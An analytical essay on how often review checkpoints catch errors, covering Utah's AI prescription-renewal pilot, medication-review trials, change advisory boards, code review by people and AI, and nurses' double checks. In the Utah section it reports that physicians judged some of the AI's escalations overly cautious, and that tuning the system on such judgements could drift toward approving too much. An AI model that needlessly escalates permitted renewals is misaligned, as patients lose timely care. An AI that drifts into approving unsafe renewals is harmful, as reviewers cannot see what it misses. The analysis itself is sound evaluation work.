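The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first physician did not approve, a second one looked at the case, and in 97% of the recommended renewals at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were right and the rest overly cautious. For every 100 requests, this gives:

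| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 65.5 |
| AI recommends renewal, first physician objects, second would renew | 4.3 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither physician would renew yet | 2.2 |
| AI escalates, physician agrees | 19.3 |
| AI escalates, physician finds this overly cautious | 8.7 |

The first physicians therefore objected to about 6.5 renewals per 100 requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that these objections were requests for more information, such as a laboratory result. An objection caught an error only if the information showed that the patient shouldn't have the drug, and the published percentages don't include what the physicians learned. If we treat the second physician's view as correct, a third of the objections (2.2 per 100 requests) were potential catches and two thirds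 were differences of judgement. The true number of catches could be anywhere from zero to 6.5 per 100 requests.

The objections were probably more than noise. If both physicians had objected to 9% of renewals at random, the second would have upheld only about 0.6 of the 6.5 objections. But if the second physician could see that a colleague had objected, some of the agreement may have been deference.

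The rise from 91% to 97% is partly a product of the procedure. The second physician saw only the cases the first had objected to, so the second review could add approvals but not remove any. If the second physicians had reviewed all 72 renewals and been as strict as the first, they would have objected to about 6.5 of them, including 4.3 that the first physicians had approved.

A more serious gap is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney diagnosis, the AI and both physicians could approve the drug, and the case would count as agreement. The catch rate depends on how often this happened. The Office could measure it by comparing a sample of approved renewals with the patients' full records, or by using test patients whose invented histories contain a reason not to renew.

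The escalations may be the more informative part of the results. Physicians judged that about 19 in 100 requests needed more than automatic approval. The pilot had no comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way, so we can't tell whether the AI found more problems than clinicians working through an ordinary renewal queue would have.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and good results bring the company closer to renewing prescriptions without them. The sample was also small. Even if none of the 250 patients in phase one had suffered serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. The Office's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months, but this means only that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any. Doctronic also rated the risk of each disagreement between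 the AI and its physicians, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". If those ratings are right, the phase-one review was preventing fairly small harms.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs in response to the overly cautious escalations. This would create a further risk, because reviewers can see when an escalation was unnecessary but can't see that a renewal was wrong if the decisive fact is missing. A system tuned on their judgements would therefore tend to approve more over time. The Office seems aware of this risk. It called overcaution welcome in a new system and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

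### The dispute over the pilot

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members asked the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or interactions may have appeared. They warned that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

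The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) cited the AI's limited role, the automatic escalations and, above all, the physician who reviewed every renewal in phase one. It claimed that, with that review in place, the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

The board compared the AI with how a doctor ought to renew a prescription, but its letter gave no evidence of how often doctors do it that way. The state compared the AI with ordinary renewals, which its memorandum described as a queue with little individual review. Two weeks earlier, in April, the state had relied on physician review as proof of safety. If the memorandum is right, a renewal that meets the usual standard of care may still catch few errors. In that case, the board's argument is a reason to improve ordinary renewals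 as well as to restrict the AI.

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself establish safety. It asked for independent studies that would also look for clinically significant problems the system misses, in effect a request for a catch rate. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that supported suspension, worried that physicians under time pressure would become a rubber stamp. It wanted records of every time a clinician overrides the AI. Such records would be useful, but an override count has the same weakness as an approval rate unless someone also checks the cases clinicians did not override.

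The state changed the pilot. The May memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free telehealth appointment, and record why any patient declined both. The Office decided against requiring this, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. It also proposed removing flecainide from the list. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, later reported that one drug had come off the list and that the state had started an independent evaluation.

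According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and the Office had set up a joint working group with the board. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported further pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had decided to sign on. The independent evaluation will provide the most evidence about safety if it checks approved renewals against outside information. Recalculating the agreement rate would mainly confirm that Doctronic had calculated it correctly.

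### What trials of medication review found

In *Randomised controlled trial of clinical medication review by a pharmacist*, the British researchers Zermansky, Petty and colleagues (2001) tested a more careful review of long-term prescriptions. They assigned 1,188 patients aged 65 or over with repeat prescriptions to a pharmacist's review or to usual care. Over a year, patients in the pharmacist's group averaged 2.2 changes to their repeat prescriptions, compared with 1.9 in the usual-care group. Drug costs rose less in the pharmacist's group. The researchers found no effect on hospital admissions or deaths, although a trial of this size could easily have missed a modest one.

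Patients in the comparison group had almost two prescription changes each without the pharmacist, so ordinary care was already altering many prescriptions, for good or bad reasons. The pharmacist's review added about 0.3 changes per patient. Counting every change in the pharmacist's group as a catch would have overstated the effect about sevenfold.

A more intensive review can also backfire. *Does home based medication review keep older people out of hospital?* (Holland, Lenaghan and colleagues, 2005) describes the HOMER trial, which studied 872 patients over 80 who had just come home from an emergency hospital stay. Pharmacists visited half of them at home to review their drugs. Over six months, these patients had 30% more emergency admissions than the others. The visits may have made patients quicker to seek help, or the advice may have confused some of them.

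Searching the records for specific dangers has worked better. In the PINCER trial, reported in *A pharmacist-led information technology intervention for medication errors*, Avery, Rodgers and colleagues (2012) used computer searches in 72 general practices to find hazards such as patients with asthma taking beta blockers, which can narrow the airways. Half the practices received only the results, while the other half also had a pharmacist work with them to correct the problems.

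Six months later, at-risk patients in the practices with a pharmacist had lower odds of still having the problem. The odds were 27% lower for beta blockers prescribed to people with asthma, and 42% lower for anti-inflammatory painkillers prescribed without stomach protection to people who had had an ulcer. Older patients on certain heart and blood pressure drugs had 49% lower odds of having missed the recommended blood test.

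Many of these patients were probably on repeat prescriptions, so ordinary renewals had not caught the hazards. The search could find them because it checked every patient's record for a specific combination, whether or not a renewal was due. It could not find hazards that nobody had written into it. The trial measured risky prescribing rather than injuries, but the ways these hazards can hurt people are well known.

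If ordinary renewals catch few errors, prescribers could issue longer prescriptions that need fewer renewals. King, Miani and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research on this in *Impact of issuing longer- versus shorter-duration prescriptions*. Nine studies suggested that patients with longer prescriptions take their drugs more reliably. Weaker evidence suggested that longer prescriptions may waste more medicine. The review found no eligible studies of patients' health, so it can't show whether fewer renewals meant more missed problems.

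The finding on reliability matters because requiring a renewal can harm a patient who runs out of a drug. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its price. Both numbers are rough, and renewals can account for only part of that 30%. An assessment of renewals still has to count lapses in needed drugs as false alarms that can harm patients.

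### Renewals in hospital: catheters, antibiotics and automatic stops

Some hospital treatments need renewing every few days. A urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder, raises the risk of infection for as long as it stays in, and the patient may stop needing it before anyone takes it out. Saint, Wiese and colleagues (2000) asked doctors and medical students about patients in their care (*Are physicians aware of which of their patients have indwelling urinary catheters?*). They did not know that the patient had a catheter in 28% of cases, rising to 41% when the patient had no good reason to have one.

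To limit unnecessary catheter use, a hospital can use a reminder, which leaves the catheter in unless someone acts, or a stop order, which requires its removal unless someone gives a reason to keep it. In *Stop Orders to Reduce Inappropriate Urinary Catheterization in Hospitalized Patients*, Loeb, Hunt and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 692 patients in three Canadian hospitals to a stop order or usual care. Under the stop order, nurses removed the catheter once the patient no longer met any of the listed criteria for keeping it. Patients with stop orders had 1.7 fewer days of unnecessary catheter use than those receiving usual care. Infection rates were similar, at 19.0% with stop orders and 20.2% without.

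Meddings, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, pooled studies of reminders and stop orders and found 52% fewer catheter infections per day of catheter use. Most of the studies compared wards before and after introducing these measures, so other improvements made at the same time may explain part of the drop. The evidence that reminders and stop orders lead staff to remove unneeded catheters is stronger than the evidence that they prevent infections.

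Catheters are a favourable case for a recurring checkpoint because the nurse can see the catheter, the criteria fit on a card, and whoever finds an error can usually correct it within minutes. By contrast, a clinician renewing a blood pressure drug may need a test that nobody has ordered and a history held by another clinic.

Doctors often start antibiotics before they know what is causing an infection. In an antibiotic time-out, they reconsider the prescription after two or three days, when laboratory results have arrived. Thom, Tamma and colleagues tested time-outs in six hospitals (*Impact of a Prescriber-driven Antibiotic Time-out on Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Patients*, 2019). More of the treatment was appropriate, but patients did not spend fewer days on antibiotics. Doctors have new information to review at a time-out, which they often lack when a renewal falls on a fixed date.

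Stop orders are riskier for drugs than for catheters. If a drug is ordered without a set duration or number of doses, US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme, must automatically stop it after a period that their medical staff choose. A patient with an infected heart valve may need an antibiotic for six weeks. If the order expires after seven days and nobody notices, the patient misses doses.

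Suppose 1,000 drug orders expire, 50 of them for drugs the patients no longer need. If staff forget to renew 2% of the other 950, the stop order ends 50 unnecessary treatments and interrupts 19 necessary ones. It does more good than harm only if the average interruption is less than about 2.6 times as harmful as continuing an unnecessary treatment. That seems doubtful for a seizure drug or a blood thinner. A reminder avoids these interruptions, but the unnecessary treatments continue when nobody responds to it.

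Loeb and colleagues found that staff had to reinsert the catheter for 8.6% of patients in the stop-order group and 7.0% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Studies of expiring drug orders should likewise report how often staff had to restart a drug after its order expired.

### How often should someone renew a treatment?

The best interval depends on how quickly treatments go wrong. Suppose a treatment becomes wrong at a rate of λ per year, each year of undetected wrong treatment causes a loss of L, and one check costs c. (The L here is a loss per year, unlike the loss per harmful item in the formula for a single review.) If someone checks every T years and a check finds every problem, a treatment that goes wrong between two checks continues for half an interval on average. The yearly cost per patient is then about

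c/T + λ × L × T/2.

The first term is the cost of the checks, which falls as they become rarer, and the second is the harm done while patients wait for the next one. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / (λL)).

In an invented example, a check costs $20, the treatment has a 2% chance each year of becoming wrong, and an undetected error costs $5,000 per year. The best interval between checks is then about 7.6 months, at a yearly cost of about $63. Missing the best interval somewhat adds little, since checking once a year costs $70, but checking every month costs $244.

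The formula explains why a catheter needs a daily check and a cholesterol pill doesn't. If a catheter has a 20% chance of becoming unnecessary each day, each unnecessary day costs $30, and each check costs $2, then the best interval between checks is about 20 hours. The Utah Office's proposals follow the same logic. It proposes that people on blood thinners see a physician after about 90 days and then have a review twice a year, and that people on long-term prednisone, a steroid that can weaken bones and raise blood sugar, have a visit after 60 days and then every quarter.

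Cheaper checks justify shorter intervals. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Medical Economics. With c = $4 and the other numbers unchanged, the best interval falls to 3.4 months, close to the 90-day renewals that Doctronic offers. But c should also include the harm done when a renewal interrupts a sound treatment. If one check in 100 leads to a lapse that costs the patient $1,000, this adds $10 to the cost of each check, and the best interval for the original $20 check rises from 7.6 to 9.3 months.

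All of this assumes that each check finds every problem. If each check instead has an independent 50% chance of finding a given problem, later renewals can catch what earlier ones missed, and about 6% of the problems remain after four renewals. The best interval between checks is then shorter, about 4.4 months.

If the check always misses the same half of the problems, the best interval lengthens to about 10.7 months, because each check has fewer problems it can find. For example, a clinician who sees only dispensing records will overlook failing kidneys at every renewal, so half the problems remain however often the patient renews. Two renewal processes with the same 50% catch rate can therefore need opposite changes, and the catch rate from a single round of checks doesn't show which change each one needs.

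Prescription renewals probably resemble the second case more than the first. The same screen shows the same kind of information each time, and a patient who forgot to mention a diagnosis at one renewal may forget it again at the next. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to the patient to tell the original prescriber about a renewal, so the prescriber, who is most likely to know of a reason to stop the drug, may never hear that it was renewed.

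Different information helps more with such hidden problems than another renewal does. In the example, suppose the half of the problems that the check can't detect last five years before something else reveals them. These hidden problems would cost about $250 per patient per year, while the checks and the detectable problems together cost $45. A yearly $30 blood test that revealed half of the hidden problems would prevent about $110 of that loss.

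## Do approvals of software changes catch errors?

Clinicians who renew prescriptions seldom learn which renewals were mistakes. Software companies can more easily identify their mistakes because many log every change to a live system and every failure that follows.

Suppose an engineer at a bank wants to change how the payment system rounds foreign currency. The engineer submits the new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read before it joins the main code. Automated tests run the code on cases with known answers. A colleague then peer-reviews it, asks for corrections and approves the result. On the project behind Google's Chrome browser, reviewers approve by typing "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". At many large companies, the change next goes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that approves changes to live systems, often at a fortnightly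 meeting. Finally, the team releases the change, perhaps to a tenth of customers at first, and restores the old version if something breaks.

A peer reviewer and the board must both approve a change, but the reviewer reads the code, while the board works mainly from a written request that describes the change. The board also comes after the tests and the peer review, so its value depends on how often it catches errors that they missed.

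### A million changes at financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, asked 23 banks, insurers and other firms for their records. Its report, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), covers more than a million changes that the firms made in 2019. The report uses "incident" to mean an unplanned interruption or loss of quality in a computer service, or a fault that has not yet affected one.

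| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major (high risk or high impact) | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency (needed as soon as possible) | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The rates are approximate because the review reports a total of 13,767 incidents in one place and nearly 20,000 in another. About 14% of the incidents affected customers.

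Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA wrote that this raises questions about how well boards work as a safeguard. However, the approval rate alone doesn't show what share of harmful changes the boards caught. If they reviewed all the major changes and rejected 10%, they rejected about 7,600, and the 68,000 they approved caused 2,600 incidents. The boards would then have caught about 74% of harmful changes if every rejected change was harmful, or 10% if they rejected changes at random.

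The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. An average firm in the sample made about 3,000 major changes, and at the average failure rate about 110 of them would have led to incidents. Unless these firms had a far lower failure rate than the rest, their boards approved many changes that led to incidents.

The boards may still have prevented some harm without rejecting anything. A board can ask for another test, or move a database upgrade so that it doesn't fall on the night of the payroll run, and the change then counts as approved. The FCA suggests that many boards perform this kind of "flight control". It would help most when changes that are each sound conflict with one another, which a peer reviewer who reads one change at a time can easily miss.

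The FCA's figures don't show whether boards prevent incidents. Major changes, which get the most scrutiny, go wrong more than twice as often as others, but firms send them to a board because they are risky. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time. Without a board, that rate might have been 6%, in which case boards prevented more than a third of the incidents, or it might have been the same, in which case they prevented none. People at the firms attributed the higher incident rate of major changes to their complexity and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller parts.

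The same problem appears in a statistical model that Meta built to predict which code changes will cause outages. Changes with more reviewers were riskier. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) explains that experienced engineers sense when a change is dangerous and ask more people to review it. The correlation therefore doesn't show that removing reviewers would make a change safer.

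Emergency changes get a faster, lighter approval and fail slightly less often than changes in general, but this doesn't show that full approval adds nothing. An emergency change often repairs something that is already broken, and the FCA points out that if the repair fails, staff may record this under the open incident instead of opening a new one. Emergency repairs may also be smaller than ordinary changes and have several engineers watching them. At some firms, almost 20% of all changes were labelled as emergencies, so the label probably covered some routine work too. And with 33,000 changes, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point could easily be chance. A trial that let randomly chosen changes skip the board would avoid these problems, and a firm with the average of 35,000 changes a year would have just enough changes to run one.

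### Slow approvals and large batches

DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software, reported in 2019 that teams delivered software more slowly when they needed approval from a board or a senior manager outside the team. It found no evidence that a more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA recommends having a colleague review each change while the work is under way and leaving the rest of the checking to automated tests and monitoring. The colleague's review also meets the common legal requirement that nobody approve their own change.

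DORA also suggests how approval boards could raise failure rates. If approval takes two weeks, a team will save up its changes and release them together. If each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, a release with 20 changes fails about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰), compared with 1% for a release with one change. DORA reports that its data support the link from heavy approval to larger batches and higher failure rates.

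Part of that link is arithmetic. Twenty changes contain the same number of faults on average whether the team releases them together or one by one, so a higher failure rate per release need not mean more faults. But batches make failures harder to fix. Engineers know where to look when a release with one change breaks the website, but a release with 20 changes leaves them with 20 possible causes, and going back to the old version also removes 19 changes that may be fine. The outage is therefore likely to last longer, which a count of failed releases would not show.

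The FCA's records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, also show that firms releasing smaller changes more frequently had fewer and milder incidents per change. But those firms tended to have newer systems and more automation, either of which could explain the result.

DORA warns companies against responding to outages with more approvals, because slower approval leads to larger batches of changes, more problems and then more approvals. After a run of outages at Amazon's online shop in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied having such a rule. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the company said that only one of the incidents it discussed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code.

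DORA's evidence has serious limits. Its respondents report their own failure rates, and people who resent their approval board may remember the delays it caused better than the errors it caught. Each survey also covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the board or the failures came first. Suppose companies with fragile systems set up boards that cut their share of failed changes from 15% to 10%, while companies with sturdier systems have no boards and also see 10% fail. A survey of both groups would find no link between boards and failures, even though the boards prevented a third of the failures at the companies that had them. The finding on speed is more convincing, because waiting for approval takes time.

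### Evidence in favour of change management

The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements for changes had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements. Experience with a stable process may well help. But a firm that has just had a bad outage is likely to rewrite its rules, so new arrangements could result from incidents as well as cause them. Governance also includes much more than a board, such as who owns a risk and who has to know about it.

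In the same review, firms that described more of their work as DevOps, the approach DORA favors, had a slightly higher failure rate. In DevOps, the same people write and run the software and automate its release. The sample had only 23 firms, so the regulator drew no definite conclusion.

*The New Change Management*, by an analyst at the research and consulting company Forrester, reports that effective change management was strongly correlated with systems staying up more of the time. The analyst objects to citing DORA as proof that companies need no change process, since DORA compared central with local approval. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because if the people surveyed rated their own process, those whose systems rarely failed would tend to call it effective.

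The two camps partly agree. In Forrester's data, sending every change to a board regardless of risk did not correlate with availability, business results or failure rates. DORA would keep the board for coordination between teams and for decisions that trade speed against business risk, but it doubts that people far from the code can spot errors in it. None of these sources measured what share of errors a board catches, which a company could do by deliberately adding flawed change requests to the agenda.

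### What peer reviewers find

DORA would move approval from boards to colleagues, so it matters how many errors colleagues catch. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites work by Beller and colleagues, who found that 75% of review comments concerned maintainability, such as confusing names or duplicated code, and 25% concerned what the code does. According to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), only about 1% of comments address security.

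*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research that found no comments on 64.7% of the pull requests it studied and an "LGTM" ("looks good to me") on 18%. Some of these approvals were surely careless, but a careful reviewer may also have nothing to say about a sound change.

The share of review comments that point out bugs doesn't show what share of the bugs reviewers catch. If 25 of 100 comments point out bugs, the code may have contained 25 bugs or 250. Comments on style may also prevent bugs later, because the next engineer is less likely to misread the code.

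*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives more direct evidence. The researchers put known problems, including logic errors and untidy code, into small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the problems. They knew they were in a study, so busy reviewers at work may find fewer.

Other reviews in the experiment began with a list of comments from ChatGPT, which already contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. The developer's review was then a primed check, meaning a second check by someone who has seen the first checker's results. These developers' final reviews also contained a median of 50% of the problems. If they had found half of what ChatGPT missed, as developers did when they reviewed a program without the list, the total would have been about 71%. Instead they found roughly one in seven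 of the remaining problems. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and concentrated on the lines it had marked. Today's models would produce a better list, but a reviewer could still follow it too closely. A company can avoid this by showing the AI's comments only after the person has finished reviewing.

Researchers have studied whether review prevents bugs in released software by comparing parts of a program that got more review with parts that got less. McIntosh and colleagues linked more active review with fewer defects after release. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) later repeated the analysis in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, first with the original data on Qt, a toolkit for building software, and then with data on Chrome.

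The link between review and later defects changed from one release to the next and depended on which other variables the researchers included. Models without review measures predicted defects as well as models with them, or better. Code that had been buggy before tended to be buggy again, and larger components had more defects. Changes without any discussion were associated with later defects, but mainly because they tended to occur in files with a long history of bugs. McIntosh, who discussed the results with Krutauz and colleagues, thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones.

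This weakens the case for using the number of comments or reviewers as a sign of quality, but it does not show that review is useless. Chrome requires a review of every change, so the study compared more discussion with less and had no unreviewed code to compare against. If the first reviewer catches most of what any reviewer can, further discussion would make little difference to defects, even though the first review reduced them a lot.

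### Reviews of code written by AI

AI agents now write much of the code that reaches peer review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects and found no recorded review for 61%. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59% had comments only from AI reviewers, 10% only from people, and 31% from both.

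The difference from human-written code is smaller than it looks from these numbers. In projects with both kinds of code, at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI's pull requests and 31% of those by humans. AI reviewers joined in more often when an AI had written the code. Of the human comments on AI-written code, 26% were instructions to an agent, such as "fix the failing test", compared with under 2% on human-written code. Some people probably also read the agent's work before it became a pull request, which would leave no record.

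People may put more effort into the reviews they do conduct. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Extra rounds can mean closer scrutiny or worse code. Studies listed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) disagree on whether projects accept AI-written changes more or less readily.

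AI reviewers comment on different things from human reviewers. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), 75.9% of the comments by CodeRabbit, a popular tool, concerned what the code does, while the split is roughly reversed for human reviewers. Developers rejected over half of CodeRabbit's comments. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. A rejected comment may have been wrong, trivial, or right but unwelcome, so these figures are at best a rough guide to false alarms.

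The best estimate of an AI reviewer's catch rate comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 real bugs from public projects and gave AI reviewers the pull request that had introduced each one. Within its top five comments, the best AI reviewer, which used a Claude model, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged and 64.2% of those found only afterwards.

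The second figure roughly measures the share of bugs that AI review would add to the catch, because the project's human review and tests had already missed these bugs. It covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and the benchmark did not count false alarms. The AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, partly because many of the bugs there could be confirmed only with knowledge of the wider project.

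The two figures also allow a rough estimate of what a person adds to an AI reviewer. If human reviewers caught 50 of 100 bugs, the same rate as in the seeded experiment, the AI would find about 40 of those 50 and 32 of the 50 that people miss. People would catch about 10 of the remaining 28, or 36%. This estimate combines two very different studies and assumes that people review independently of the AI. A reviewer who reads the AI's comments first would probably add less. The human contribution may also be shrinking, since the share of all the bugs that the best model found rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026.

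### Letting people review only the risky changes

If reviewers have limited time, a company can direct them to the changes most likely to do damage. Meta has published the most detailed record of this. It used to block all code changes at sensitive times such as holidays, when traffic is high and few engineers are on hand. It later asked experts to name the sensitive parts of the code and held back only changes to those. Applied to past data, the experts' choices would have held back 27% of all changes and 38% of those that caused outages, which is only modestly better than chance. A statistical model that held back the same number of changes would have held back 61% of those that caused outages.

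Meta calls the model's output a diff risk score ("diff" is its word for a code change). The model uses facts such as how many lines changed and whether the files were involved in earlier outages. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) compared this model with a language model that also reads the code. The table shows the share of severe outages each would have captured in past data.

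| Share of changes held back | Chosen at random | Statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 89% |

The tenth of changes that the language model rates riskiest accounts for about 42% of outages. If a reviewer is equally good at spotting problems in any change, an hour spent on this group prevents about four times as much harm as an hour spent on changes picked at random. But the other nine tenths account for 58% of outages, so a company that reviewed only the riskiest tenth would depend on tests and other safeguards to prevent most outages.

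In the winter 2023 freeze, Meta used the statistical model to hold back 16% of changes, and about a third of those went ahead after the developer gave a reason. Engineers released 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, and outages fell by 52%, according to Mockus and colleagues. That is about 66% fewer outages per change. There was no comparison group, so other improvements during the year may explain part of the drop. Still, the results suggest that holding back most changes was unnecessary. Meta later reported that the score had helped it eliminate major freezes.

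The people who handled exceptions also behaved differently from the FCA's boards. During a three-day test in July 2023, developers escalated 1.0% of all changes for approval, and approvers accepted only 28% of those (0.28% of all changes). Saying no was probably easy, since the change could go out a few days later. But these approvers saw only a small number of changes, which a model had already marked as risky and for which the developer had no standard excuse.

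Meta also ran a randomised trial of extra review, which is rare in this field. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, covers 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Half followed the normal process. For the other half, the software assigned an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to release a change without dealing with the risk.

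The additional step led to 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. Nearly 10% more changes had a final version below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers did not reject significantly more changes, so a count of rejections would have missed the effect. Authors instead withdrew or reworked their changes after reading the comments. The rejection counts of change advisory boards may miss effects in the same way.

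The trial did not report data on outages. It measured safety by the same risk score that triggered the warning, and an author could avoid the extra reviewer by lowering the score, even if the change was no safer. Some of the abandoned changes may have been sound.

Meta has removed human review from many low-risk changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, an automated reviewer. RADAR excludes sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting rules, and checks the change's risk score. A language model then reads the change and must rate it safe with high confidence. Recurring AI-written changes qualify only if changes of the same kind have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. Of the changes written by humans, only the safest 5% qualify by default.

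RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Incidents were one fiftieth as common among the changes it reviewed as among others, and engineers undid the reviewed changes a third as often. Most of this difference could come from how changes were selected for review. Based on the figures in the table, outages would be about an eighth as common in the half of changes with lower risk scores as in the riskier half, even before review. The stricter limits and the exclusions would widen the gap.

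The case for removing the checkpoint depends on whether human reviewers would have stopped the incidents that occurred. Adams and colleagues appear to report in a footnote that experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none. If so, human review would have added almost nothing to the share of errors caught in these changes. But the experts worked for Meta, and the paper does not give the number of incidents, which may have been very small.

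## Do double checks and signatures catch errors?

Many hospitals require two nurses to confirm the drug, dose and patient before giving certain medicines, and then sign for the check. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors.

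Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, led a study that followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Observers recorded each step. A reviewer compared these records with the patients' charts without knowing which doses two nurses had checked.

Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, meaning that the second nurse works out what the patient should get without hearing it from the first. Nurses did this for only 36 doses (1.0%). For another 3,296 (92.5%), they did a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 doses (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none. If the nurses signed for every completed check, about 99% of the signatures were for primed checks rather than the independent checks that the policy required.

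There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. These counts are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except late doses. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double check (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The mandatory checks may therefore have had no effect or cut the odds by a third. The estimate is imprecise because few doses went without a check.

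### When nurses chose to double-check

Policy let nurses decide whether to have the other 1,577 doses, such as creams, vitamins and inhaled drugs, double-checked. They asked for a second check on 416 of them. These had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest, and the adjusted odds of an error were 0.71 times as high (0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from wrong doses.

The gap between 0.89 and 0.71 is small enough to be chance, and the range for mandatory checks includes the estimate for optional ones. The data therefore don't establish that double checks work only when nurses choose to do them.

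The optional checks may not have caused the lower error rate either. Nurses were more likely to ask for one when they weren't doing something else at the same time, and they may make fewer mistakes then anyway. The researchers adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for everything that affects how careful a nurse is at the time. But if nurses asked for checks on the doses that worried them, those doses were harder than average, and the checks helped more than the error rates suggest.

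In the optional group, all but seven of the 416 checks were primed, so if the checks did reduce errors, a primed check can be useful. But the medicines were mostly low-risk, and the result can't show what would happen if nurses could also choose whether to double-check morphine or chemotherapy.

Each second check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 checks, not counting time spent looking for a colleague. If the optional checks prevented eight errors per 100 doses, preventing each error took about 80 minutes of a nurse's time. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. At 6.4 minutes per check, preventing one of those errors would take about 124 hours. The two studies clearly counted different things as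 errors, so a hospital has to decide which errors matter before it can judge whether its checks are worth the time.

### Trials with planted errors

Planting errors and randomly assigning nurses to single or double checks avoids the problem of who chooses to check. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) did this with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treating a simulated patient. According to ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*, 54% of the single-check group noticed a wrong vial, compared with 100% of the double-check group. A dose that was wrong for the patient's weight was much harder to spot: two of 22 pairs found it with a single check and seven of 21 with a double check, a difference that could be due to chance. Four pairs in the single-check group double-checked anyway, which probably reduced the measured difference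 between the groups.

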